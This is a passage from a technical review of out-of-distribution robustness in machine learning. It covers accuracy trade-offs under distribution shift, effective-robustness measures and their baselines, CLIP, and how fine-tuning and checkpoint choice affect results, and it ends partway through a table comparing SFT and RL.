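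|---|---|---|
| Abstracts of research papers | Accuracy on papers from another period | Clear trade-off |
| Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy | Clear trade-off |
| CivilComments (online comments) | Worst-group accuracy | Clear trade-off when the whole network is fine-tuned, minimal when only the last layer is trained |
| Yearbook portraits | Accuracy on portraits from another period | Mostly rising, with a small trade-off among the best models |
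| Hospital readmissions | Accuracy on records from another period | Mostly rising |

The research abstracts are stronger evidence about natural shifts than Waterbirds, because their shift is the passage of time. Waterbirds is synthetic, and worst-group accuracy focuses on examples where the spurious feature is likely to mislead the model, so a trade-off there is unsurprising. The yearbook trade-off is small, but it appears among the best models, where researchers are most likely to be comparing methods.

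Teney and colleagues also found cases in other researchers' results where robustness falls as in-domain accuracy rises, including some that those researchers had not highlighted. One paper's tables show this trade-off on three tests of whether one sentence follows from another, a task known for shortcuts in its training data. The same paper's question-answering experiments, where the distribution shifts are milder, show a positive correlation between the two.

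### How in-domain selection hides a trade-off

In the two-feature example, suppose a researcher trains models with every value of p and keeps those with at least 94% in-domain accuracy. Only models with p above 0.93 remain, and all of them score between 10% and 15% OOD. This discards the model that scores 80% on both distributions. The remaining models differ by at most one point in-domain, so modest differences between seeds could hide the relationship between in-domain and OOD accuracy. Someone looking at these scores could conclude that all models of this kind fail OOD and that in-domain accuracy is unrelated to the failure.

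Teney and colleagues criticize two studies for selecting models in this way. In *Back-to-Bones*, Angarano and colleagues compared network designs for domain generalization and concluded that modern designs matter more than specialised training methods. They chose models by accuracy on validation data from the training domains and trained each for a large, fixed number of epochs. This setup was unlikely to reveal the benefit of a method that lowered in-domain accuracy or helped only early in training.

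The other study is *Spawrious* (2023), in which Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues introduced a benchmark with deliberate spurious correlations. They tuned their baselines for in-domain accuracy, and every method scored 98–99% in-domain. They reported no correlation between in-domain and OOD accuracy, which is accurate, but the tuning had left almost no in-domain variation for OOD accuracy to correlate with. This matters especially because they built the benchmark to contain the kind of shift that should produce a trade-off.

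In-domain selection is still reasonable for estimating how a method will perform when no OOD data are available, which is why DomainBed uses it. But the selected models shouldn't be treated as evidence about whether a trade-off exists. On Colored MNIST, for instance, DomainBed's in-domain rule excluded much more robust IRM models.

### How far the counter-evidence goes

The selection argument applies to some earlier studies better than others. Wenzel and colleagues tried many learning rates and training lengths in part of their experiments, then kept four combinations that included the best-performing models, which may have excluded models that would have revealed a trade-off. Miller and colleagues, however, included weak models and tested networks after every epoch on several datasets, and the points still followed the line. Biased selection can't easily explain those results, so the rising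 line on CIFAR-10 is probably real. A small trade-off among the best models could still be hard to see in a plot that covers such a wide range of accuracies.

The ordinary classifiers on Camelyon17 differ little in in-domain accuracy, so the slope of the pattern is somewhat uncertain. But selecting classifiers by in-domain accuracy does the most harm when a small in-domain loss comes with a large OOD gain. The pattern is clearer among the diverse classifiers, though their training encouraged them to differ. They show that the same network features can support classifiers with higher OOD and lower in-domain accuracy, but not that ordinary training would find such classifiers.

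Another objection is that retraining only the last layer may not represent how whole networks behave. Fine-tuning whole networks also produced trade-offs on two other datasets, Waterbirds and CivilComments, which partly answers this objection. On CivilComments the trade-off was larger with full fine-tuning, which fits other evidence that robustness can decline during fine-tuning. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had trained entire deep networks with the diversity method because of the computation required.

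Other models may avoid the trade-off found among these. Teney and colleagues point out that the best methods on Camelyon17, which use extra knowledge about the task, beat both the highest in-domain accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy in their experiments. The results also don't establish how common trade-offs are, which the researchers say is difficult to estimate. They claim only that nobody should assume a positive correlation before checking.

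Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) later showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data, combined with nuisance features that don't help with the real task, can also be enough to make in-domain and OOD accuracy negatively correlated. For a linear classifier, they proved a lower bound on the OOD error and described the noise and nuisance features that make this bound large. This suggests that whether a trade-off appears can depend on the quality of the training data as well as on the shift.

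### Do the benchmarks contain the right shifts?

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) take in-domain and OOD accuracy rising together as a sign of a problem with the benchmark. They argue that many popular test sets used to measure robustness to spurious correlations don't contain shifts that make those correlations harmful. On these test sets, ordinary training often achieves the highest OOD accuracy.

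This can happen in the two-feature example if the spurious feature is right for 90% of OOD inputs instead of 10%. OOD accuracy is then 80 + 10p, which rises with in-domain accuracy, and the model that relies entirely on the spurious feature does best on both tests. The same holds whenever the spurious feature is right for more than 80% of OOD inputs, because it is then more reliable than the robust feature. On such a benchmark, a method scores lower for removing the spurious feature.

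*Spawrious* had already raised a similar complaint about the satellite images in WILDS, noting that the test images come from later years and do not reverse the spurious correlations in the training data.

In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen says the field tends to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accurate performance in deployment. A benchmark without harmful shifts would seem to confirm that assumption.

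The argument supports choosing different benchmarks to test methods against spurious correlations, but it doesn't show how often trade-offs occur. If researchers rejected every test set with a rising line, they would find trade-offs more often because of which test sets remained. A test set with a rising line may also represent its application accurately, and if the shift in that application is mild, the extra in-domain accuracy is worth having.

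### Trade-offs hidden inside an average

A test set can also contain a harmful shift that affects only some of its examples. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched existing OOD test sets for such examples with a method called OODSelect:

1. They train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same in-domain data and measure each model's in-domain accuracy.
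2. They record which OOD examples each model gets right.
3. They fix a subset size and search for the OOD examples that make the correlation between in-domain accuracy and accuracy on the subset as low as possible.
4. They measure the correlation again with models that played no part in the search.

The table shows the largest subsets they list with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. The percentages follow from the counts.

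| Test set | OOD examples | Largest subset with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

The correlation was 0.86 on the full set of chest X-rays but −0.60 on the selected 77%. Both can be true because a correlation measures how consistently two scores move together, not how far they move. Suppose switching to a better model lowers accuracy from 70% to 68% on 77% of the images and raises it from 40% to 80% on the rest. Overall accuracy then rises from 63% to 71%. A negative correlation on a large subset can therefore involve only a small loss of accuracy.

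Searching for a negative correlation could produce one by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues ran several checks. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the search was not just collecting difficult or mislabelled images. The negative correlation on X-rays also remained, though weaker, when the models used for the search and those used for the final measurement came from different families of network. These results make a chance pattern in a particular group of models unlikely. But the search and the final measurement use the same OOD examples, so the checks don't show that new examples of the same kind would behave the same way.

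It is less clear what the selected examples have in common. In Terra Incognita, the subset includes partly hidden bobcats and infrared photographs, while the examples left out include centred bobcats in daylight. Among the X-rays, "Pleural Other", a category of chest conditions, accounts for 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set, a modest difference. The researchers used AI models to describe what set the selected photographs apart, but the results were inconsistent. They note that many predictive features may be impossible for people to recognize or put into words.

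They also tested vision-language models without training them on the benchmarks' in-domain data. The correlation for these models stayed positive even on the selected subsets, at 0.62 or higher. The researchers caution against reading this as robustness, because both sets of images could be unfamiliar to such a model, or it could have seen both during pretraining. In either case, the comparison is no longer between in-domain and OOD data.

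The preprint calls the rising line "often an artifact" of averaging over varied examples, while the published abstract says it "can be an artifact". The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, since the subsets range in size from 6% to 77%.

These results are compatible with those of Wenzel and colleagues, who limited their claim to test sets that were not chosen adversarially. OODSelect chooses examples to produce a negative correlation. Wenzel and colleagues also warn against generalizing from test sets built this way, though they consider them useful for documenting a model's particular weaknesses. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that good average performance doesn't make a correlation harmless. For example, a link between occupation and gender may hold in both training and test data, so a model that relies on it can score well overall while doing worse for people who don't fit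 the pattern.

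## How can models with different in-domain accuracy be compared?

On datasets where in-domain and OOD accuracy rise together, almost anything that improves a model's in-domain accuracy also raises its OOD score. To find out whether a method made a model more robust, a researcher therefore has to account for in-domain accuracy. The common ways of doing so can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

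### Why raw accuracy and the raw gap both mislead

Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two models. The first scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, while the second scores 90% and 76%. The second model's OOD accuracy is one point higher, but it loses 14 points under the shift and the first loses only 5, so Taori and colleagues would call the first more robust.

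Ranking models by the gap between their in-domain and out-of-distribution accuracy can mislead, because the gap itself depends on accuracy. A model that guesses at random has no gap because it is equally bad on both test sets. Among highly accurate models, the gap tends to shrink as accuracy improves because the models make fewer mistakes of any kind.

The gap also leaves out changes that cancel each other. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's predictions on each image before and after a perturbation. The drop in accuracy equals the share of images that go from right to wrong minus the share that go from wrong to right. An 8-point gap could mean that 8% of the answers became wrong and none became right, or that 18% became wrong and 10% became right. This comparison needs two versions of every image, so it works for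 artificial corruptions but not for newly collected photographs.

### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues proposed comparing each model with what ordinary models of the same in-domain accuracy achieve. *Effective robustness* is a model's OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy predicted from its in-domain accuracy. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a set of baseline models, usually ones trained without any special method for robustness, and measure both accuracies for each.
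2. Fit a straight line to the transformed accuracies: logit(OOD) = w · logit(in-domain) + b.
3. Put the new model's in-domain accuracy into this equation and convert the result back to a percentage.
4. Subtract this prediction from the model's actual OOD accuracy.

The logit of an accuracy p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer. An accuracy of 50% has a logit of 0, 80% has 1.39, 90% has 2.20 and 99% has 4.60. Like the probit scale, the logit scale spreads out scores near 100%. A logit z corresponds to an accuracy of 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

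Suppose the line fitted to the baseline models has w = 1 and b = −0.8. The shift then multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(−0.8), or about 0.45, whatever the model's in-domain accuracy. A baseline model with 80% in-domain accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, which fall to about 1.8 to 1 on the shifted data, an accuracy of 64.3%. The table applies this line to two invented models.

| | Model A | Model B |
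|---|---|---|
| In-domain accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| OOD accuracy | 72% | 82% |
| Gap | 8 points | 8 points |
| OOD accuracy as a share of in-domain accuracy | 90.0% | 91.1% |
| Predicted OOD accuracy | 64.3% | 80.2% |
| Effective robustness | 7.7 points | 1.8 points |

Model B's OOD accuracy is 10 points higher than Model A's, and the gap between in-domain and OOD accuracy is the same for both. But baseline models gain about 16 points of OOD accuracy when their in-domain accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, so B's effective robustness is about 6 points lower than A's. If B were a new version of A, its developers could correctly report better OOD accuracy, and a critic could correctly report lower effective robustness.

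### What the first large test found

Taori and colleagues applied the measure to 204 ImageNet models, evaluating them under 213 conditions. They fitted the lines to 78 standard models. The other models included 86 with an intervention meant to improve robustness and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet provides.

On natural shifts, most of the interventions gave little or no effective robustness. The models that rose above the line on new photographs were mainly ones trained on more data, and their gains were small. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 gained 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5. More data did not always help. One network trained on 300 million images from a Google collection gained 1.1 points, but another trained on the same collection fell 0.23 points below the line.

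The researchers also trained networks on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet's images. Accuracy fell, but the networks stayed on the line. This suggests that effective robustness depends less on the amount of data than on its content, though they only tested datasets up to the size of ImageNet.

The result for interventions had exceptions. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, combining two data-augmentation methods gained 11.2 points. Adversarial training, which trains a model on images with tiny changes designed to fool it, helped with small differences between neighbouring video frames. On one video dataset, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points.

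That last figure is less impressive than it looks. Taori and colleagues also define *relative robustness*, a model's OOD accuracy with the intervention minus its OOD accuracy without it. On the same video dataset, adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks averaged −8.5 points, so the original networks would have given a user more correct answers. The training had lowered accuracy on ordinary frames, which lowered the predicted OOD accuracy so much that the networks still scored above it. Taori and colleagues therefore ask that a useful intervention improve both measures.

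### CLIP and the role of training data

Versions of CLIP, a network that learns from captioned web images, were the first models to score far above the line relating in-domain accuracy to out-of-distribution accuracy. CLIP can classify images "zero-shot", by matching them to class names without training on ImageNet's labelled photographs. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that zero-shot CLIP reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under natural shifts by up to 75%. On ImageNet-V2, most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy, while CLIP models lose about 6.

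Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, looked for the cause of CLIP's robustness. CLIP differs from an ordinary classifier in several ways, including its captions, its training objective and its 400 million training images. To isolate the effect of the captions, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 of ImageNet's training images, then trained CLIP on the images with this text and an ordinary classifier on the same images with class labels. The CLIP models stayed roughly on the line for ImageNet models, so learning from language did not make them more robust.

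In a second experiment, they used YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million captioned images. They trained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it with class labels obtained by searching the captions for class names. This method used no language model, yet it matched the performance of CLIP training. They concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more diverse training images. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) supports this with CLIP models trained on different data sources, finding that changing the pretraining distribution can improve effective robustness.

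### How the in-domain test set can choose the winner

All of these comparisons used ImageNet accuracy as the in-domain score, even for models that were not trained on ImageNet. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that this choice can determine the result.

One study compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test set. In a plot of OOD accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models and looked more robust. The researchers then made a second in-domain test set from held-out YFCC images. When they plotted the same OOD accuracies against accuracy on that set, the ImageNet models were mostly above the YFCC models.

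The reversal happens because models usually do worse on a test set that doesn't match their training data. Suppose a model trained on other photographs scores 70% on ImageNet, while an ImageNet-trained model of similar quality scores 80%. The line from the worked example predicts OOD accuracy of 51.2% for the first model and 64.3% for the second. Unless the first model's actual OOD accuracy is also at least 13 points lower, its lower ImageNet score gives it higher effective robustness.

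Shi and colleagues' remedy is to control for accuracy on both in-domain test sets at once. The prediction becomes

logit(OOD) = w₁ · logit(accuracy on set 1) + w₂ · logit(accuracy on set 2) + b,

which is a plane instead of a line. Effective robustness is still the actual OOD accuracy minus the prediction. To fit the plane, they trained models on each dataset alone and on mixtures of the two in various proportions, so that the baseline would not favour either kind of model.

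The table shows average effective robustness in points. The single in-domain set is CIFAR-10 in the first row and ImageNet in the others. The four test sets are ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, which has objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Models | Shifted test data | One in-domain set | Two in-domain sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | CIFAR-10.2 | 3.91 | 0.56 |
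| CLIP trained on YFCC | Average of four test sets | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| CLIP trained on LAION | Average of four test sets | 5.96 | 0.00 |
| Downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION | Average of four test sets | 22.59 | 1.30 |

In the first row, models trained on ImageNet appear to handle a new version of CIFAR-10 better than models trained on CIFAR-10 itself. Nearly all of this advantage disappears once the comparison also accounts for their ImageNet accuracy.

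Some of the shrinkage in the first three rows is automatic, because those models were used to fit the baselines and a plane always fits the same points at least as well as a line. But the improvement is too large for that to be the main reason. For the comparison between ImageNet and LAION models on ImageNet-R, the share of variation the baseline explains rises from 0.216 to 0.982.

The last row is a stricter test because Shi and colleagues did not use the downloaded models in the fit. The results behind its average vary by dataset. These models still have an effective robustness of 7.49 points on ImageNet-R, down from 39.80, but they fall slightly below the plane on ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

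### Is CLIP robust?

Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models generally don't have higher effective robustness than standard classifiers. CLIP's OOD accuracy is still high, but this finding changes what one can infer from its small drop in accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. Neither test set comes from CLIP's training distribution, so the 6-point drop measures the difference in accuracy between two sets of photographs that both differ somewhat from its training data. An ImageNet model's 12-point drop is measured from its accuracy on data from its training distribution.

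However, LAION includes sketches and paintings, so accuracy on a LAION test set partly reflects skill with those styles. Controlling for this second in-domain score will therefore remove some of CLIP's measured advantage on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. The method assumes that the two in-domain sets are close to each other compared with the OOD data, which is doubtful when one of them contains the OOD styles.

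Mayilvahanan and colleagues later trained CLIP on data from which they had removed renditions. With networks trained on ImageNet as the baseline, this CLIP had much lower effective robustness on renditions than CLIP trained on all kinds of image, but about the same on shifted sets of photographs. Its advantage over the baseline on photographs is relative to ImageNet accuracy alone, so Shi and colleagues' criticism still applies.

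Fang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both attribute CLIP's advantage to its training data, but the former call it robustness and the latter treat it as a confounder to be removed. CLIP's accuracy on sketches matters to someone choosing a model to label sketches, whatever its source. But this evidence gives little reason to expect CLIP's way of learning to help much on a kind of image missing from its training data.

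The two-set measure is also hard to apply to many current models. It requires knowing every model's training data, which rules out models whose data is private. Adding a third or fourth training distribution would mean training many more baseline models. Shi and colleagues recommend the two-set measure only for comparing models trained on different data, and alongside the single-set version.

### The baseline is a choice too

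Effective robustness depends on which models define the line, so its zero point is not fixed. If the baseline models in the worked example had been somewhat better under the shift, with b = −0.5 instead of −0.8, model A would score 1.2 points instead of 7.7 and model B would score −2.5 instead of 1.8, even with no change to either model. Changing the slope as well could reverse their order.

Some recent papers avoid the baseline by dividing OOD accuracy by in-domain accuracy. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots from camera images and instructions, reports this ratio for seven models, which are too few to fit a reliable baseline. CogACT succeeds on 94.00% of normal tasks and 58.33% of perturbed ones, so it retains about 62% of its success rate. AVA-VLA scores 95.00% and 49.67%, so it retains about 52%. CogACT would also rank above AVA-VLA on OOD accuracy, on the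 gap and against any rising baseline, because it does better under perturbation despite starting slightly lower.

The ratio can mislead when the more accurate model also does better on shifted data. In the worked example, a baseline model with 80% in-domain accuracy retains 80% of that accuracy on shifted data, while one with 90% retains 89%. The ratio is 9 points higher for the second model even though both are exactly on the line, so it tends to favour accurate models.

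In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, Ponnock (2026) calls the ratio "effective robustness" and notes that this conflicts with the term's older definition. The study includes fifteen networks that learned by copying another network's attention maps, which record how strongly each part of an image influences the others. Networks that trained longer had higher ratios, with a correlation of 0.978 between the ratio and the stopping epoch.

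In an appendix, Ponnock recalculated the scores as distances from a fitted line. The correlation became negative, at −0.56, −0.69 or −0.85 depending on which models formed the baseline. The longer-trained networks gained OOD accuracy, but less than the line predicted from their in-domain gains, as with model B in the worked example. Ponnock warns that the baselines were weak because all 24 models had in-domain accuracies between 82.5% and 89.3%. Even so, a reader who saw only the phrase "effective robustness" could not tell whether longer training had helped or hurt.

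For the main conclusions, Ponnock instead compared networks with nearly equal in-domain accuracy, where both definitions give the same ranking. This comparison doesn't need a line, but it requires copies of the networks saved throughout training, and the copy that matches another network's accuracy may not be one anybody would use.

### When there is no line

*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) notes that the definition relies on a linear relationship between the two accuracies after the logit transformation. As the previous section showed, not every shift produces one. On ImageNet-A, where accuracy stays near chance and then climbs steeply, Taori and colleagues fitted two separate lines, and Shi and colleagues left the dataset out. Software can fit a line and return a value for every model even when the points show no linear trend, but the line's prediction then means very little. Shi and colleagues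 suggest using their method only when the fit is good enough.

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reports a case with no clear trend under provenance shift, in which the link between a label and the source of the data changes. Across five training runs with different seeds, in-domain worst-group accuracy did not strongly predict OOD worst-group accuracy. Five runs of one method are weak evidence about models in general, but a baseline fitted to these runs would be unsound.

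### Whether a trade is worth making

Effective robustness isn't enough to decide whether to use a model, even with a good line and a suitable in-domain test set. Every model on the line scores zero, so a model with 60% in-domain accuracy scores the same as one with 90%, though almost anyone would prefer the second. A model can also score higher by losing in-domain accuracy, because the loss lowers its predicted out-of-distribution accuracy. The inverted guesses on VQA-CP's yes/no questions would score very well for this reason.

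A method can have positive effective and relative robustness even if it greatly reduces in-domain accuracy. Suppose a method starts from a baseline model with 90% in-domain and 80.2% OOD accuracy, and produces one with 72% and 81%. Its relative robustness is 0.8 points. The line from the worked example predicts 53.6% OOD accuracy for a model at 72% in-domain, so its effective robustness is 27.4 points. Both measures are positive, but the method lowered in-domain accuracy by 18 points and raised OOD accuracy by less than one.

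A driving study, *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026), reports a more realistic trade-off. A model trained under one set of driving conditions scored 100% on those conditions and 60.6% on an unfamiliar urban test. Adding a second set of conditions to its training changed these scores to 98.3% and 70.1%. Effective robustness can't describe this trade-off because the logit of 100% is infinite, so the accuracies themselves are more useful. If a car met only the original and urban conditions, and every error were equally serious, the second model would make fewer errors whenever urban driving made up more than about 15% of the total. But accuracy on another unfamiliar test fell from 99.3% to 96.5%, so which model is better also depends on how often the car would meet those conditions.

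## How do fine-tuning and the choice of checkpoint change the result?

Most models that researchers now test out of distribution were pretrained on a large general collection and then fine-tuned on data for a particular task. A researcher can stop fine-tuning at any point, and each checkpoint has its own in-domain and OOD accuracy. Two papers can therefore report different robustness for the same model fine-tuned on the same data because they tested different checkpoints.

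### Robustness that peaks and then fades

Further training on in-domain data often raises accuracy on both distributions. Effective robustness, which is OOD accuracy minus the value that a baseline predicts from in-domain accuracy, can fall at the same time because the prediction rises too. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fitted this baseline for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, a new test set made by repeating the original collection procedure:

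logit(OOD) = 0.8318 · logit(in-domain) − 0.4736.

The table applies their line to two checkpoints of an invented model.

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain accuracy | 90% | 97% |
| OOD accuracy | 83% | 92% |
| Predicted OOD accuracy | 79.5% | 91.8% |
| Effective robustness | 3.5 points | 0.2 points |

The later checkpoint is 9 points more accurate out of distribution, but baseline models gain about 12 points over the same range of in-distribution accuracy, so nearly all of the effective robustness is gone.

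Andreassen and colleagues found this pattern in real networks. They took six networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them to classify CIFAR-10 images. They also took larger networks pretrained on a Google collection of 300 million images and fine-tuned them to classify ImageNet. They measured in-domain and OOD accuracy after every epoch. Effective robustness generally peaked partway through fine-tuning and then faded, while both accuracies kept increasing. Networks that started from random weights never had much effective robustness. Larger networks and larger, more varied pretraining collections mostly gave higher peaks.

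The final loss of effective robustness depended on the test set. The same network, at the same ImageNet accuracy, ended with no effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 but kept some on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. The researchers could not explain the difference.

Every standard ImageNet model in the comparison misclassified the same 4.8% of the validation images. A pretrained network stopped at its peak during fine-tuning classified 237 of these images correctly, about 10%, with no visible pattern among them. By the end of fine-tuning, the images it got right and wrong overlapped much more with those of the standard models. Fine-tuning thus seems to replace some of what the network learned in pretraining with the behavior of a standard ImageNet classifier.

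Fine-tuning one network to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet examples into the fine-tuning data kept ImageNet accuracy at 63% but preserved no additional effective robustness. Gradually removing the easy training examples did not preserve any more either.

The final checkpoint is still the best choice for getting the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10.1. The peak matters for studying why pretraining helps, and a paper that reports only the final model would omit it.

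### Training the last layer first

On larger distribution shifts, fine-tuning the whole network can give lower OOD accuracy than training only its last layer. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared the two methods on six training datasets and ten OOD test sets in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. In one case, they trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. They also tried a two-step method that trains the last layer first and then the whole network.

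| Method | Average in-domain accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Last layer first, then whole network | 85.7% | 68.9% |

They explain this by the order in which the parts of a network learn. The last layer of a pretrained network usually starts from random or zero weights, because the new task has new labels. While that layer is still inaccurate, training also adjusts the earlier layers to compensate for its errors. These adjustments change the features that appear in the training data but not the others.

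A simplified version of their two-dimensional example shows how this goes wrong. Suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂, and the model computes

v · (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂),

where b₁ and b₂ are the pretrained weights, both already equal to 1, and v is the last layer. In the fine-tuning data x₂ is always 0.

- Training only v moves it to 1. The model then outputs x₁ + x₂, which is right everywhere.
- Training everything from v = 0, in very small steps, raises v and b₁ together until their product is 1. They stop at about v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. The data give no reason to change b₂, so the model outputs x₁ + 0.79x₂. It fits every training example but underestimates the effect of x₂ by 21%.
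- Training v first removes the error, so the second step has nothing to correct and the model stays right everywhere.

Kumar and colleagues proved a more general version for two-layer linear networks. In deep networks, they checked the mechanism by measuring how far features moved. On a set of animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the features of in-domain images by 0.0188 on average and those of OOD images by 0.0167. As predicted, the in-domain features moved more, but the difference is small. The two-step method moved both by about a twentieth as much, which is better evidence for the explanation.

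The choice of checkpoint doesn't explain why full fine-tuning does worse than last-layer training on OOD data. Kumar and colleagues first chose learning rates and stopping times by in-domain validation accuracy, then repeated the choice using the OOD test data, which is oracle selection. Both methods improved, but full fine-tuning still trailed on average, at 61.3% against 67.1% for last-layer training.

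Almost nine tenths of last-layer training's average advantage comes from three of the ten test sets: ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and the one based on sketches. On the other seven, the advantage averages about 1 point. Full fine-tuning wins on the two sets built to resemble the training data closely, CIFAR-10.1 (92.3% to 82.7%) and ImageNet-V2. It also won on the animal photographs when the researchers switched to a network with weaker pretraining. They conclude that full fine-tuning does harm only when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large.

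These conditions may explain why a later comparison had the opposite result. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares seven fine-tuning strategies across six training domains. Last-layer training had the lowest OOD score, 61%, and full fine-tuning had the highest, 73%. These seem to be each run's peak scores, but given Kumar and colleagues' oracle experiment, that probably doesn't explain the reversal. Differences in the features and shifts are a more plausible explanation. The result rules out last-layer training as a generally safer choice.

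### Averaging the weights before and after fine-tuning

Researchers can also combine the two ends of a fine-tuning run. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, took the weights of CLIP before fine-tuning, θ₀, and after it, θ₁, and averaged them number by number:

θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁.

At α = 0 the averaged model is the original, and at α = 1 it is the fine-tuned one. The values in between trace a trade-off curve. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks normally produces one that does no better than chance, but it works here because fine-tuning started from the original model.

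The table shows results for a large CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet. The last column averages ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| Whole network fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Whole network, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |
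| Whole network, best α for each column | 87.1% | 77.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning gains 9.6 points on ImageNet and loses 4.8 on the shifted sets. Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models produces a model that scores higher than either on both ImageNet and the shifted sets. Wortsman and colleagues studied why in the simpler case where only the last layer changes, so averaging weights is equivalent to averaging outputs. The original and fine-tuned models make different mistakes. The fine-tuned model is more confident on ImageNet and the original is more confident on the shifted images, so the more accurate model tends to determine the averaged prediction in each case.

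These results also suggest a limit to the advice to train the last layer first. Wortsman and colleagues started with a working last layer, built from CLIP's text descriptions of the classes, and fine-tuning the whole network still lowered accuracy on the shifted sets. A good starting layer may reduce this loss but not prevent it.

### Choosing the mixing weight

Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift, so users need no OOD data to choose α. On six further shifts, including satellite images and wildlife photographs, this default beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1.7 to 23.2 points and lowered in-domain accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

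It isn't the best value for every model, though. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) combines weight averaging with a different fine-tuning method and finds that a middle value of α no longer gives near-optimal results. Another option is to choose α using in-domain validation data, as *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) does for CLIP on the tumour slides of Camelyon17, with 0, 0.5 and 1 as the candidates.

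The last row of the table takes the best α separately for each column instead of using either rule. Its two figures therefore describe different models, much as with the retrained copies in visual question answering. On ImageNet-R, for example, the averaged model reaches its highest score, 90.3%, at α = 0.2. Its ImageNet accuracy at that setting is 83.2%, well below the 87.1% in the table's last row.

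Choosing α on ImageNet-R would therefore gain 0.9 points on that set over the default and lose 3.6 points on ImageNet. Trying another α requires no new training, so a researcher can test dozens of values on the OOD set in an afternoon. Wortsman and colleagues label the row as optimal and use α = 0.5 for most of their comparisons. Across four versions of the experiment, the best α improved the combined average of ImageNet and the shifted sets by at most 0.4 points, so their main result doesn't depend on oracle selection.

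Other fine-tuning settings leave more room to choose a model by its OOD scores. With a smaller CLIP model, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies 0.3 points apart, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points. Such models are hard to distinguish by in-domain validation, but anyone who looked at the OOD scores would know which one to report.

### Does supervised fine-tuning memorize?

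The same questions have come up with language models, which developers fine-tune in two main ways. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers as training raises the probability it gives to each next piece of the example. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers commonly apply SFT first and RL second.

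Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, argued that the two methods differ in kind. In one of their tests, a card game, the model must combine four card values, using each once, to make 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the OOD test, where the prompt includes the new rule. In a second task, street navigation, the model learns to give compass directions such as "north" and must then use relative ones such as "left".

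An 11-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on one rule and tested on the other. The OOD scores in the table are the share of games won in the card game and the share of correct steps in navigation.

| Task | Starting score | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
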